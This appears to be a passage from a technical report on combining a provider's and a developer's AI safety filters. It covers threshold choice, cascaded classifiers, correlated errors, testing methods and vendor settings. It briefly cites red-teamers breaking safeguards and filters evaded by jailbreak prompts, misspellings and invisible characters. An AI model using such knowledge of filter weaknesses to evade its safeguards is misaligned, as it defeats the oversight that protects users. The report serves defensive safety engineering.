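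### What to do when the filters disagree

Economists have studied the same arrangement for investment projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two bureaus both accept it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either of two firms accepts it. Letting a request through corresponds to accepting a project, so the block-if-any rule is a hierarchy and the confirm rule is a polyarchy.

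If each screener accepts a given project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that one screener accepts the project and the other rejects it. Choosing between the two organisations therefore means deciding whether to accept projects on which the screeners disagree.

With both thresholds at 1.73, the nursing app's filters disagree on 18 harmful requests and 797 harmless ones. Letting these requests through adds about 913 units of loss and blocking them adds 797, so the block-if-any rule has the lower total loss, at 866 against 982 for the confirm rule. The confirm rule would have the lower total if missing a harmful request counted less than about 44 times as much as blocking a harmless one.

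But this comparison can't settle which rule is better, because it keeps the thresholds fixed and each rule has its own best thresholds. Sah and Stiglitz showed that screeners should be stricter in a polyarchy, where nobody rechecks what they accept. Similarly, the best thresholds under the confirm rule are much lower, at 1.08 each. They bring the cost to about 465, slightly better than the 497 for the best block-if-any pair. For the teenagers' chatbot, the best confirm pair costs about 1,550 and the best block-if-any pair 1,330. The block-if-any rule is therefore better when a miss is extremely harmful, while an application with a moderate cost ratio could gain by requiring agreement. Sah and Stiglitz also found that the ranking of their two organisations could reverse once the screeners adjusted.

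### Why each party's best reply may not be enough

Engineers have studied how to set thresholds jointly for networks of radar and sonar sensors. Tsitsiklis sets out the general theory in *Decentralized Detection* and credits Tenney and Sandell (1981) with the first analysis. Each sensor makes its own observation and sends one of a few possible messages to a centre, which makes the final decision. If the observations are independent in the sense used above, the best policy for each sensor is still to compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold. But the best threshold for each sensor depends on the error rates of all the others, so the thresholds must jointly satisfy a set of equations.

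One way to solve the equations is to let the parties take turns choosing the best reply to each other's threshold. In the nursing app, the provider starts at 1.73 and the developer replies with 2.48. The provider then moves to 2.13, which lowers the cost from 632 to about 517, and the developer's next reply, 2.27, lowers it to about 501. Both thresholds approach 2.23. Irving and Tsitsiklis (1994) proved in *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* that, for two identical, independent sensors with bell-shaped noise, the best shared rule performs as well as any pair of different rules.

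Taking turns doesn't always find the best set of rules, however. Tsitsiklis calls a set of rules person-by-person optimal if no party can improve the result by changing only its own rule. The best set always has this property, but a worse set can have it too, and turn-taking that reaches such a set stops there.

Suppose two filters give scores so close to zero or one that their owners can only switch them on or off. The provider's filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests and blocks 12 percent of harmless ones. The developer's filter misses 20 percent and blocks 10 percent. With the nursing app's costs, these illustrative figures give the following totals.

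| Filters in use | Cost per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5,000 |
| Developer's only | 1,990 |
| Provider's only | 1,438 |
| Both | 2,109 |

If only the developer's filter is on, the cost would rise if the provider switched its own on or the developer switched off, so neither has a reason to change its setting alone. Replacing the developer's filter with the provider's would save more than a quarter of the cost, but they can do this only by changing both settings at once.

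Equal thresholds aren't always best, even for identical filters. Tenney and Sandell gave an example with two sensors, which Tsitsiklis retells, where far more damage is done when both are wrong at once than by two separate errors. If that damage is great enough, the sensors should use different thresholds so that at least one is almost certain to be right.

So far, both parties have been minimising the same total. If the provider and developer disagree about the cost ratio, adjusting their thresholds in reply to each other can lead to a result that is worse for both. Suppose the provider puts the ratio at 500 and the developer puts it at 50. They stop adjusting when the provider's threshold is 1.26 and the developer's is 2.76. The filters then miss 1.7 harmful requests and block about 1,050 harmless ones. If both had used 1.71, the filters would have missed 1.0 and blocked about 840. Both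 errors would be lower, so both parties would be better off whatever ratio they believe in. The provider wants more strictness but can only tighten its own filter, where each further detection brings many false alarms. Getting some of those detections from the developer's filter would cause fewer false alarms, but the developer has no reason to tighten it without an agreement.

### Passing on a verdict or a score

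A block also discards information. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) shows that two sensors in sequence, where the second makes the final decision knowing the first one's verdict, do at least as well as two sensors reporting separately to a centre. The second sensor can always apply the rule the centre would have used, and it may have a better one.

In the nursing app, the provider could keep its threshold of 1.73 but attach a warning to requests above it instead of blocking them. About 18 percent of the requests with a warning would be harmful, so the developer should block them at a score of 0.71 or more on its own filter. It should block requests without a warning at 2.48 or more. The two filters would then miss 4.0 harmful requests and block 163 harmless ones, for a total loss of about 364. That is lower than the loss from the best pair of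 thresholds under either simple rule, even though the provider's threshold has not changed.

A numerical score is more useful still. If the developer had the provider's score, it could average that score with its own and block at 1.61 or more, which would cut the cost to about 236. Even a coarse scale might capture much of this gain. Tsitsiklis reports that systems whose sensors choose among four or five messages sometimes perform almost as well as a centre with all the data.

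The obstacle is that the provider must let flagged requests through and trust the developer to handle them. That may be acceptable for overdose questions from nursing students but not for questions about nerve agents. Sequential systems also accumulate delays from stage to stage, and their performance drops considerably if a link breaks, as Viswanathan and Varshney point out.

### Cascades and human review

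A cascade uses the confirm rule to save money. A cheap filter scores all the traffic and passes on only the requests it flags, and a more expensive filter makes the decision on those. If the cheap filter costs *c*₁ per request, the expensive one *c*₂, and the share passed on is *e*, the average running cost per request is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. With the nursing app's confirm thresholds of 1.08, the expensive filter would check only about 1,480 of every 10,000 requests.

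Anthropic uses a cascade to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the low-compute stage can raise many false alarms because a flag there leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the details and compares four designs. "Attempts" in the table are queries by people paid to break the safeguards.

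| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

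In the two-stage cascade, the first filter uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sends about 10 percent of traffic to it. Because the first filter runs on everything, it still accounts for 77 percent of the total compute. The last design replaces it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so the first stage adds almost no compute. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

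The last design doesn't follow the confirm rule exactly, because it combines both stages' scores for an escalated exchange, weighting the probe at 55 percent and the larger classifier at 45 percent. This keeps some of the information that a flag alone would lose.

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the evidence on errors is weaker. The three newer designs had one, two and five serious weaknesses, which are too few to rank them. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless queries. That drop is measured from the 0.38 percent reported for the original system, but the paper gives 0.073 percent for the previous generation. The paper also counts refusals as a share of all queries, so the 0.05 percent includes any refusals of harmful queries. Anthropic has kept the approach. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*,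 a probe and a second model also screen Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks, and flagged exchanges go to an older model.

In any cascade, a later, more compute-intensive filter can't correct mistakes on requests that earlier filters don't pass to it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that starts with simple text patterns, continues with a classifier that runs on ordinary processors, and sends requests to a small neural network only when the classifier's score is within 0.15 of the 0.5 cut-off. In a test on 3,196 attacks from collections that the classifier had not been trained on, the first two stages alone missed 2,307. The full cascade passed a fifth of the traffic to the neural network and caught 397 of those, but still missed about 60 percent of all the attacks, compared with 2.5 percent for the neural network alone.

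The cascade cost an estimated $3.58 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for running the neural network on everything. For almost any serious harm, the extra misses matter far more than that saving. Widening the escalation margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the cascade's F1 score on the unfamiliar attacks from 0.478 to 0.573, but the neural network alone scored 0.981. Even on familiar attacks, the cascade scored 0.911, lower than the ordinary classifier (0.968) and the neural network (0.960). Adding the text patterns lowered the cascade's score because a stage that makes final decisions adds its own errors.

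The last stage can also be a human reviewer. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a moderation system should send an item to one. They trained a small model to estimate whether a language model's verdict was correct, using the probabilities behind the verdict, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. The system escalates an item when the estimated chance of a correct verdict falls below a threshold. With GPT-4o mini on a public set of moderation texts, this method escalated 16 percent of items, compared with 37 percent for the best simpler method, and reduced the reported cost from $132 to $38.

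The fall in cost is smaller than it looks. Bachar and colleagues' formula adds a charge for every error that gets through and subtracts a credit for every error a reviewer catches, so each caught error counts twice. If each is counted once, the cost is roughly $120 for the new method and $220 for the simpler one. Using no reviewers cost $127. The new method is clearly better at choosing what to escalate, but even with it, human review barely paid for itself in this test.

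Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64 percent of the cost of an error, so a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a review, checking an item is worthwhile once the chance of a miss reaches 1 percent. The study assumes that reviewers are always right and that misses and false alarms cost the same, so its thresholds would not suit an application where misses are much worse.

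### What each party needs to know about the other

Under the block-if-any rule, the developer needs the provider's miss rate and false-alarm rate, measured on traffic like the application's own. The miss rate matters far more, because (1 − *f*) stays close to 1 for any tolerable filter. A rough estimate is enough. If the nursing app's developer thought the provider missed 20 percent of harmful requests when it actually missed 10 percent, the developer would set the threshold at 2.25 instead of 2.48, and the cost would rise by only about 2 percent. Under the confirm rule, the factor (1 − *f*) / *m* becomes *f* / (1 − *m*), so the provider's false-alarm rate matters most. The developer therefore also needs to know whether a flag from the provider blocks the request or only adds a warning.

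The provider needs the same figures from the developer, but they vary by application, and some developers run no filter. If the provider relaxes its threshold from 1.73 to 2.23, the cost falls by 135 units per 10,000 requests when the developer has a matching filter at its best setting, but rises by 304 units when the developer has no filter. A provider that sets one threshold for many applications like the nursing app should therefore relax it only if about 70 percent or more of the traffic passes through a good second filter. Without that information, the cautious choice is to set the threshold as if the provider's filter were the only one, which means extra false alarms for users of applications that have their own filters.

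The developer also needs to know when the provider's filter changes or fails. A developer who has raised its threshold to 2.48 because the provider filters at 1.73 catches only 70 percent of harmful requests when the provider's filter is down. The cost rises from 632 to about 1,570, whereas it would be 924 if the developer had returned to 1.73. On a service such as Azure, where requests go through unfiltered during an outage, the developer's software should check for the error message and switch to the stricter threshold until the provider's filter works again.

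## When two filters make the same mistakes

When both thresholds are chosen together, the nursing app's two filters produce a loss of 497 units per 10,000 requests, compared with 924 for one filter. That reduction depends on the filters making independent errors, so that each catches most of what the other misses. If both tend to miss the same harmful requests, adding the second filter reduces the loss by less.

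### What correlated errors cost

Let ρ be the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same requests. Under the block-if-any rule, a harmful request gets through when both filters miss it, which happens at the rate

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both filters would miss if they were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to stacks of AI safeguards and notes that it is exact when both filters judge the same input. The formula also gives the share of harmless requests that both filters flag if false-alarm rates replace miss rates.

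At the jointly chosen threshold of 2.23, each filter misses 22 percent of harmful requests. With ρ at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.048 + 0.5 × 0.172, or 13.4 percent, instead of 4.8 percent. If only the misses are correlated, the loss rises from 497 to about 926, so the two filters do no better than a single well-set one. If the false alarms are correlated too, the loss is about 862. Shared false alarms reduce the loss under this rule because two flags on the same harmless request block it only once, so the number of harmless requests blocked falls from 255 to 191.

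The next table uses the same ρ for misses and false alarms. It also keeps ρ fixed when the thresholds change, which is a simplification.

| ρ | Joint miss rate at 2.23 | Cost at 2.23 | Best shared threshold | Cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 497 | 2.23 | 497 |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 643 | 2.14 | 633 |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 862 | 2.00 | 795 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 1,228 | 1.73 | 924 |

As the correlation ρ rises, the best shared threshold falls back towards 1.73, the best setting for a filter working alone. Two companies that relax their thresholds to 2.23 because they count on each other will do worse than one well-set filter once ρ passes about 0.58. If they set their thresholds to allow for the correlation, the second filter still saves about 14 percent when ρ is 0.5.

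Correlated errors do more damage under the confirm rule, which works well only if the two filters rarely raise false alarms on the same requests. If both thresholds stay at 1.08, which suits independent filters, an increase in ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises the harmless requests blocked from 194 to about 790 and the cost from 465 to about 994. Moving both thresholds to 1.42, the best shared value for that correlation, lowers the cost to about 835. For the nursing app, the confirm rule is therefore slightly better than block-if-any when errors are independent and slightly worse when ρ is 0.5.

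ρ alone can be misleading when the two filters' miss rates differ, because it then can't reach 1. Suppose the provider's threshold is 1.73 and the developer's is 2.48, so that their filters miss 10 and 30 percent of harmful requests, respectively. If the developer's filter misses everything that the provider's filter misses, it prevents no additional harm, yet ρ is only 0.51. Reports that give a correlation should therefore also give the joint miss rate.

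### Why filters fail on the same items

Two filters built independently can still make correlated errors, because some items are hard for every filter. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for software in 1985. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining the outputs by vote. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. The probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ² across inputs, which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

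In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

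Suppose that 80 of the nursing app's 100 harmful requests are easy and each filter misses 7.5 percent of them, while the other 20 are hard and each filter misses 80 percent. Suppose also that the filters' errors are independent within each group. Each filter still misses 22 percent overall, but about 13 of the 100 requests get past both, and ρ is 0.49. Buying the second filter from a different company would not help unless that filter tended to miss different requests.

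Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much difficulty matters in practice. They put seven safeguards around a small open model, tested each one separately on 100 kinds of harmful request, and recorded which kinds got through. The average correlation between pairs was 0.585, excluding one safeguard that stopped nearly everything. It fell to 0.171 once they allowed for how readily the unprotected model answered each kind of request. Two test runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. They worded the requests differently for each safeguard, so these figures describe which kinds of request get past several safeguards. The correlation could be different in a live stack where both filters read the same words.

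Shared components can add to the correlation. Filters trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns. Hartmann and colleagues cite a hate-speech dataset in which 70 percent of the sexist tweets and 90 percent of the racist ones came from a single author. Two filters trained on it might both learn to recognise one person's style.

Labelling rules matter too, because two filters with the same list of categories have the same gaps. Majhi and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 1B, a small filter from Meta, on prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, and it caught essentially none. Its 14 categories cover harmful subjects, but many of these prompts didn't openly mention any. A second filter built on the same categories would probably have missed them too.

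Filters may also share a base model or a vendor. A developer who builds on OpenAI's API and uses OpenAI's free moderation service as a second filter has two filters from one company. The two filters may share training data and labelling rules, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

### How much real filters' errors overlap

Majhi and colleagues compared a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier based on word frequencies, with the small neural network from their cascade. On 5,924 test prompts, each got about 4 percent wrong, and 23 percent of the errors overlapped. The researchers concluded that the two classifiers fail on largely different inputs and used this to justify combining them.

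The 23 percent figure supports a weaker conclusion. If it is the share of all misclassified prompts that both classifiers got wrong, about 90 prompts fooled both. Independent classifiers with the same accuracy would share only about 10 errors, or 2 percent of the total. The correlation is therefore about 0.35. For pairs of their simpler classifiers, Majhi and colleagues also report how many prompts only one of the two got right, which allows the same calculation.

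| Pair of classifiers | Prompts both got wrong | Share of all errors | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words, SVM on words and letter sequences | 190 | 72% | 0.83 |
| SVM and decision trees, both on words and letter sequences | 139 | 51% | 0.67 |
| SVM and small neural network | about 90 | 23% | 0.35 |

The overlap shrinks as the designs become less alike, which supports mixing designs even though the errors are far from independent. These figures combine misses and false alarms, and they come from classifiers trained on the same data. A provider's and a developer's filters might have less in common.

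You can't tell from similar overall scores whether two filters make the same mistakes. When Majhi and colleagues disguised the prompts with misspellings and invisible characters, the F1 scores of two larger neural filters fell to 0.684 and 0.687. One still caught 86 percent of harmful prompts but raised many more false alarms, while the other caught only 56 percent and raised few.

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or changing files. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five filters that decide whether to allow an agent's proposed action. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were general-purpose language models. All five judged the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

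Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 percent of those 560 actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2 percent of cases, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4 percent, and the rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independence. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, the correlation between misses ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for pairs of judges, with a median of 0.43, and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the rules paired with any judge. If the nursing app's misses had a correlation of 0.43 and its false alarms were independent, its cost at 2.23 would be about 866.

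Yang also converted each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent filters that would do equally well. Pairs of judges from the same vendor did as well as 1.22 to 1.32 independent filters. Pairing a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with the others gave 1.26 to 1.34, so changing vendor hardly helped. Changing the type of filter helped much more. Yang added either the rules or the fourth judge to each group of three judges. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

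The result for the rules needs some caution because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions, and on the third the rules missed 53 percent. Yang formally tested for independence but could not establish it because there were too few joint misses. The experiment also didn't include anyone adapting actions to get past the filters. Even so, the contrast between rules and judges is large. A developer might get a similar benefit from a filter that uses information the provider lacks, such as whether a question matches the nursing course's syllabus.

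Research on language models in general also finds shared mistakes, but the results are easy to overinterpret. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

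Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong is not very informative for moderation filters. A yes-or-no filter has only one possible wrong answer for each item, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. The more useful measure for a stack is how often both filters are wrong on the same item.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a more relevant measure, which is how often two models agree, including on their mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. If the trend extends to filters built on these models, better filters will each miss less, but stacking them will help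 less. The tests used exam-style questions, though, and a filter trained for moderation might behave differently.

Some reported correlations are high partly because of how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists overlapping training data and similar architecture and training from human feedback as possible causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcomes, so their errors would be strongly correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated.

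Studies find that commercial moderation services share some weaknesses but not others. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of cloud services, found that all of them had trouble with implicit hate speech and acted too often on speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. It also found differences, with Microsoft's service often missing hate speech and Google's tending to flag too much. The larger audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often relied on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech.

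Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave identical content to seven moderation systems and found that they often reached different decisions. For example, according to an article from their school, the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group it targets, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall meaning.

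Disagreement of this kind does not show that the filters' errors are independent. In the earlier example, the provider's filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests, and the developer's misses the same ones plus another 20 percent. The filters disagree on one harmful request in five, yet the developer's filter catches nothing that the provider's misses. Fasching and Lelkes attribute the differences they found to where each system draws the line around harmful content. Under the block-if-any rule, a user's request has to pass whichever system is stricter on its subject.

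None of these studies tested a provider's built-in filter together with a developer's own, so the correlation in deployed stacks is unknown. Until someone measures it, a developer whose filter is a trained classifier or a language model could reasonably plan for a ρ of 0.3 to 0.6, but would have trouble defending an assumption of zero.

### When the same harmless users are blocked everywhere

Shared false alarms lower the number of harmless requests a stack blocks, but they leave the affected users with fewer alternatives. Suppose the nursing app blocks a student's harmless question and the student tries another app, whose filter has the same false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second app has a 1.3 percent chance of blocking the question. If ρ is 0.5, the chance is about 51 percent. If both apps run on the same provider's model with the same filter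 settings, the student will probably get the same result from both.

Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that several firms can all make worse hiring decisions by using the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2022 whether sharing data and models leads systems to reject the same people repeatedly.

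Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random from the set, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, since all the firms used the same job description. The simulation therefore measures how similar the models' decisions were, and only part of that similarity is error.

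Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can help applicants on average because those who receive offers have more choice of employer. Moderation has no obvious counterpart to this benefit, since a student whom every app refuses isn't helped when more apps answer another student's question.

The audits suggest that those users might include people who discuss LGBTQ+ topics. If every service flags too much speech about LGBTQ+ people, someone who runs an LGBTQ+ support group will have posts wrongly flagged in one application after another. Each developer sees only a small false-alarm rate, and neither the developer nor the provider has a reason to notice that the same people are affected each time.

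### Why the companies' own logs cannot measure joint errors

Calculating ρ for misses requires both filters' verdicts on the same harmful requests, and much of this information is unavailable in normal operation. The developer's input filter usually runs first, so the provider never scores the requests this filter blocks. For answers the order is reversed, so the developer's output filter checks only what the provider let through. The logs include the harmful content that both filters miss, but no flag distinguishes it from thousands of harmless exchanges.

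Checking a random sample of that traffic takes a lot of reading. With the nursing app's thresholds at 2.23, about one in 2,000 requests that pass both filters is harmful if the filters' errors are independent, and about one in 725 if ρ is 0.5. A reviewer who read 2,000 of these requests would expect to find one harmful request in the first case and about three in the second, a difference too small to show whether the errors are independent.

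The developer can also adapt a method that ecologists use to count fish. It stops blocking for a month, records both filters' verdicts and has people check everything that either filter flagged. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and the traffic contains 100 harmful requests. Each filter catches 78, and 69 of these are caught by both. The provider's filter has therefore caught about 89 percent of the requests that the developer's filter caught. If that were its overall detection rate, its 78 catches would imply about 88 harmful requests in total. The two filters caught 87 between them, so they seem to have missed only one, but they actually missed 13. The method fails because it assumes that the filters' mistakes are independent, which is what the developer wants to test.

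A reliable test needs items that people have labeled independently of both filters. With blocking switched off, both filters score every item, and the tester counts the items they both get wrong. Harmful and harmless items need separate counts because the correlation between the filters can differ for misses and false alarms. Ideally, the tester records scores as well as verdicts, since scores give the joint error rates at every pair of thresholds, while verdicts give them only for the pair in use.

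For the nursing app, 500 harmful items would be enough to distinguish independent errors from errors with ρ = 0.5. The filters would both miss about 24 of these items if their errors were independent and about 67 if ρ were 0.5. The harmless set has to be larger because false alarms are rarer. Among 5,000 harmless items, the filters would both flag about one if their errors were independent and about 33 if they were correlated. Showing that two filters are close to independent takes more data than showing that they are not, as Yang found with 560 harmful actions.

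The measured ρ depends strongly on the mix of test items. In the example with 80 easy and 20 hard requests, a test that used only the hard ones would give a ρ of zero, although 64 percent of them would get past both filters. The test items should therefore resemble the application's traffic, and the tester should report joint miss rates for each type of content.

Yang's study shows some practical problems with such a test. In 126 of the 560 harmful cases, the written description contained a word that revealed the answer, so Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. One vendor's service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested, and in 36 of those 50 the change was visible only in the version that Yang had recorded on every call. One judge's miss rate was 1.4 percent when referrals to a human counted as catches and 9.8 percent when they didn't. A developer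 should decide before the test how to count warnings, referrals and fallbacks.

The tester should also run the items through the complete stack, since some safeguards change the prompt that later ones receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a false-refusal rate of 60 percent from tests of individual safeguards, but measured 83 percent when they ran the safeguards together.

A developer can't easily run this test alone. Most of the harmful items would have to go through the provider's live service, which may return a refusal without a score. Several hundred harmful requests from one account could also look like misuse and lead the provider to cut off the developer's access to the model. The provider would have to exempt the test account or run its own filter on the items and share the results.

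## What providers let developers adjust

Developers can rarely set the threshold of a provider's filter to any number they choose, although the calculations for stacked filters assume that each threshold's owner can. Most providers offer a few named levels, and they differ in what the levels measure, how strict the default is and whether the developer sees a score. The table compares the controls that four companies offered in 2026. Google has two rows because it offers its Gemini models through two services with different controls.

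| Service | Categories | Default | Settings | Who may switch filters off | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Blocks medium severity and above | Block from low, from medium, or only high | Approved customers | A severity label per category |
| Google Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Off, block few, block some, block most | Any developer | An error code when content is blocked |
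| Google Cloud | The same without jailbreak | Off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later | The same, plus a restricted setting that returns scores and blocks nothing | Any developer | Probability and severity scores, unless the filter is off |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13, including harassment, illicit acts and self-harm | Runs only on request | Any threshold the developer applies to the scores | Any developer | Flags and scores from 0 to 1 |
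| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Runs only if the developer adds it | None, low, medium or high strength, or the developer's own threshold | Any developer | A confidence level, or scores from 0 to 1 |

These controls cover everyday harms, and providers don't let developers adjust other filters. Microsoft and Amazon let developers set different levels for requests and answers. The nursing app's developers could use a more lenient level for requests, because questions about overdoses often look more alarming than the textbook answers to them.

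### Severity, probability and confidence

Microsoft's classifier rates the severity of content in each category as safe, low, medium or high, and Microsoft defines these ratings mainly by context. Violent scenes in fiction count as low if they don't glorify violence, so most of the fiction tool's murder scenes should pass at the default setting. References to genocide or to known mass shootings count as medium even when they don't endorse the killing. A developer of a history app may therefore have to choose the loosest setting, although Microsoft also lists history among the contexts that make content safe.

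The student's question about a fatal dose of paracetamol is harder to classify. Microsoft's safe rating for self-harm covers medical contexts, while its high rating covers people looking for ways to kill themselves, and the question could fit either. It passes at every setting if the classifier rates it safe, but all three settings block it if the classifier rates it high. If the high rating is a mistake, the developer would need permission to turn off the self-harm filter to let the question through.

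Google's Gemini API blocks content based only on the probability that it is harmful, according to Google's *Safety settings*. The best threshold also depends on severity. A filter that uses only probability would block content with a 90 percent chance of doing 5 units of harm before content with a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units, even though the expected harm is 4.5 units for the first and 10 for the second.

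According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google Cloud's default method blocks a response when either its probability or its severity reaches the chosen level, rather than multiplying the two. This applies the block-if-any rule to two scores from one filter, so it produces more false alarms than either score would alone. In one of Google's examples, a response has a hate-speech probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28, rated low. With the hate-speech filter at its strictest setting, these scores would trigger a block under the default method but not under the probability-only method.

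Google Cloud's web console offers only the probability method. A developer who tests "block most" there and then uses the equivalent API setting with the default method will therefore get a stricter filter than the one tested.

Amazon's levels measure confidence, and their names run in the opposite direction from Microsoft's. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that "high" strength blocks everything the classifier flags as harmful, even with low confidence, while Microsoft's "high" blocks only the most severe content. A developer who moved an application from Amazon to Microsoft and kept the setting at "high" would go from the strictest level to the loosest.

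Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about which severity threshold is strictest. An older guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, correctly calls filtering from low severity upwards the strictest configuration. In newer instructions, Microsoft advises developers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to relax them later. A developer who took this literally would start with the loosest setting and make the filter stricter at each step.

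### Do three levels give enough choice?

Having only three levels needn't limit developers much. Suppose a provider's levels correspond to thresholds of 2.50, 1.73 and 0.96 in the running example. A developer with any cost ratio from 5 to 500 could then choose the best of the three, and the resulting cost would be at most about a fifth higher than with a freely chosen threshold. These levels work well because each suits a cost ratio ten times larger than the previous one. Three levels bunched at one end of the scale would be much less useful.

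Developers can't tell which kind they have, because none of the four companies' documentation gives miss and false-alarm rates for each setting. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* explains that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's use and data. Microsoft therefore has a good reason not to promise every application the same false-alarm rate, but it could still publish both rates for each level on a described test set.

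Amazon comes closest to publishing error rates for each setting. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports recall above 78 percent and balanced accuracy above 88 percent in multilingual tests of the newer of Amazon's two filter versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless items let through. If both figures come from the same test and are close to the true values, the false-alarm rate is about 2 percent. Out of every 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, such a filter would catch 78 harmful ones and block about 200 harmless ones. But developers can't tell whether these figures apply to the low, medium or high filter strength.

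AWS advertises that its image and text filter detects harmful content with "up to 88% accuracy". That figure is nearly useless for choosing a threshold, because if 1 percent of requests were harmful, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99 percent accurate.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, against the detection rate at every threshold. The area is 1 for a perfect filter and roughly equal to the harmful share of the test set for a filter that guesses. OpenAI's figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The category closest to the nursing app's problem, instructions for self-harm, has the second-lowest figure, 0.673.

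These areas help compare categories, although different shares of harmful items in the tests could explain some of the differences. They don't show how many harmful items OpenAI's yes-or-no flag misses, or how a threshold of 0.4 would compare with one of 0.7. The tests also date from the classifier's release in September 2024.

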